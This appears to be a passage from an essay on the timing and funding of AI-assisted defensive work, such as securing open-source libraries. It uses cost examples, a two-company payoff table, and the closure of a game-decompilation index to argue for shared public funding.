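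Nobody knows in advance when the attack or the defense will arrive. If the defense is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the attack to a year after it, speeding it up by three months has a one-in-eight chance of making it arrive before the attack instead of after. That chance could justify paying for a defense against a disaster, but probably not one against a minor nuisance.

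A team can bring an application forward in several ways. It can collect good training examples, design tests for developers to aim for, or persuade an AI company to devote more computing power to the problem. It can also make a tool easier to use or prepare the organisations that will need it. Forethought prefers lasting contributions, such as high-quality data, to software that works around the weaknesses of one model. But it would accept short-lived software if the improvement came at a critical time or helped people produce better data.

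Such a project could also speed up AI in general, which some people think would make the world less safe. Forethought considers this unlikely to matter much for something like a negotiation tool, but a real drawback for tools that automate research. On the other hand, a team can speed up a defense on its own, while slowing down a dangerous application usually requires many competitors to agree.

Early work also teaches the people who do it. Mollick says he could not have got an AI to help him develop a game without his years of building games himself, and he calls the loss of that experience a "learning trap". So by his account, AI replaced the toolkits but not what his team had learned by making them. A reader of his essay similarly argued that people who have gone through the learning phase of a project can better judge what an AI produces. That judgment matters for defenses because a faulty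 patch can pass its tests.

A team that has decided to wait a year can still learn by translating one small library now and finding out where the tests are weak. Mollick suggests that a project meant mainly for learning should be more experimental than one meant to produce a finished product. Suppose the example team, with locked-in tools, waits until month 12.3 and needs three months to learn the job before it can use AI well. If it buys its tools and then spends three months learning, it finishes in about month 24. If it learns during the wait, it finishes in month 21.

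### Being overtaken

If a rival group overtakes Kennedy's colonists, the colonists will have spent a fortune and several generations travelling to a planet that the rivals already own.

A defender who is overtaken is in a much better position. Suppose a team spends six months repairing a software library, and a year later a new AI model can do the same repair in an afternoon. The team's users have had an extra year of protection, and the new model may even improve the repair. The team has lost only the extra money it spent and the chance to do something else with its time.

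A company that wants to sell the defense faces a different comparison. If a rival's cheaper product appears a month after its own, the company may lose most of its customers before recovering its costs. It has the same reason to hold back as Kennedy's colonists, even though its customers would be better off if it went ahead. A government or charity that cares about the protection itself needn't worry about losing the market, so it can sensibly fund work that investors would avoid.

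### When people lose their reason to take part

Projects need motivation as well as money to keep going. Mollick borrows Kennedy's phrase "incentive trap" for losing that motivation, when people put everything off because an AI may do it someday, and so miss the enjoyment of doing it themselves. In October 2026, something similar happened to hobbyists who *decompile* video games (reconstruct readable source code from the finished program).

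Matching decompilation, the strictest version of the hobby, requires code that compiles to exactly the same program as the original. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev listed the projects and showed their progress. It began in 2024, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced on 15 October that it was closing.

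In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reports Encounter's complaint that AI has "broken" the community side of decompilation. People were copying half-finished projects, completing them with AI and contributing little or nothing to the originals. The progress bars had motivated volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but had become "a hollow numbers game". Many volunteers had also wanted to understand how the games worked, which they don't learn when an AI finishes a program overnight. Encounter doesn't object to AI itself, and says it can speed up the work significantly with guidance and careful review.

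In November, McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities had given up altogether. But the programmer Simon Willison describes a hobbyist working on *Snowboard Kids 2* who switched to a newer AI model partway through and made much faster progress. The closure of decomp.dev doesn't prevent anyone from working on a game, because the site was an index.

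The example is still relevant to defense because volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. A volunteer who expects an AI, or a stranger using one, to finish the job may stop before a finished replacement exists. Later work can suffer too. Encounter pointed out that the people rushing out quick AI versions of games relied on tools that skilled volunteers had written, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). If those volunteers leave, they won't write the next set of tools. A salary might keep a professional on a project that has stopped being fun, but it would do little to keep someone who joined because it was fun.

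### Two parties who both wait

Suppose two companies use the same open-source library, and a defensive project would protect both of them, whoever pays for it. The project costs 10 if someone starts now and 2 if someone starts next year, because AI will be cheaper. Having the protection a year earlier is worth 6 to each company. For simplicity, suppose the work takes no time.

A company that pays for the project now spends 8 more than it would next year and gains protection worth 6, so it waits. The other company makes the same calculation and waits too. Together, though, they would gain 12 by starting now, for the same extra cost of 8. The table counts the value of the first year's protection minus what each company pays:

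| Decision | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays for everything now | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Both start now and share the cost | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both wait, and A pays next year | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Both wait and share next year's cost | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two companies lose 4 between them by waiting. They could avoid this loss by agreeing to pay 5 each. But each would be even better off if the other paid for everything, so the agreement has to be binding.

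The wait may last only a year. If the price falls fivefold again, from 2 to 0.4, waiting a second year saves only 1.6, which is less than the 6 that either company would gain from having the protection. Each company then has a reason to start alone, although they may still disagree about who pays the 2.

The result is worse if the price falls only when somebody does the early work. Suppose the project will cost 2 next year only if someone collects data and builds tests this year. Each company expects the lower price, leaves the preparation to the other, and finds a year later that the project still costs 10. If they again expect the price to fall, they wait again, and they lose protection worth 12 each year they do this. Their waiting prevents the improvement they are waiting for, which is not true of Kennedy's voyagers.

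### What to pay for together

Governments, charities and groups of companies can solve this problem by sharing the cost, and they may not need to pay all of it. In the example, starting now leaves company A 2 worse off than paying for the project itself next year, so a grant of slightly more than 2 would persuade it to start now. If it expects company B to pay next year, the grant has to be more than 4. Either way, the two companies and the funder are 4 better off in total, because the grant only moves money between them.

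The case for shared funding grows with the number of users. With the same costs, starting now is worthwhile for a group if a year's earlier protection is worth more than 8 in total to its members. That means an average of more than 4 each for two companies, or more than 0.008 each if a thousand companies use the library. A company that values the protection at only slightly more than 0.008 would not fund the project alone. Widely used open-source code is therefore a better candidate for public money than a program only one bank uses, because the bank gets all the benefit of protecting that program.

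Even when two companies share the funding, they may do better to delay most of the project. If a year's protection were worth only 3 to each company, they would gain 6 by starting now and pay an extra 8, so they should wait. They might still pay for the preparation now. Suppose the data and tests cost 1 this year and reduce the cost of the rest to 2 next year. The pair would then pay 3 over two years and forgo a year's protection worth 6, which is slightly better than paying 10 now. It is also much better than waiting for a lower price that never comes.

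A funder also has to estimate what would happen without the grant. In the original example, getting protection a month earlier is worth 1 to the two companies combined. If another firm would have built the same defense a month later anyway, the funder should pay no more than 1. Forethought suggests choosing work that the market rewards poorly, or that AI will be slow to automate because it depends on people or on biological experiments. For software, this could include specifying what a program should do, so that someone can later prove it does so, and writing the tests that a translation has to pass.

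Funders can also require the people they pay to share their results. At first, scientists deposited molecular structures in the Protein Data Bank voluntarily. After the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989, most journals came to require a deposit before they would publish a structure. Annual additions rose from 74 in 1989 to 1,289 in 1994, though better laboratory methods also contributed. A similar rule for publicly funded security work could require teams to publish their tests and failed translations as well as the finished code. Teams would have to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers can learn from the same data.
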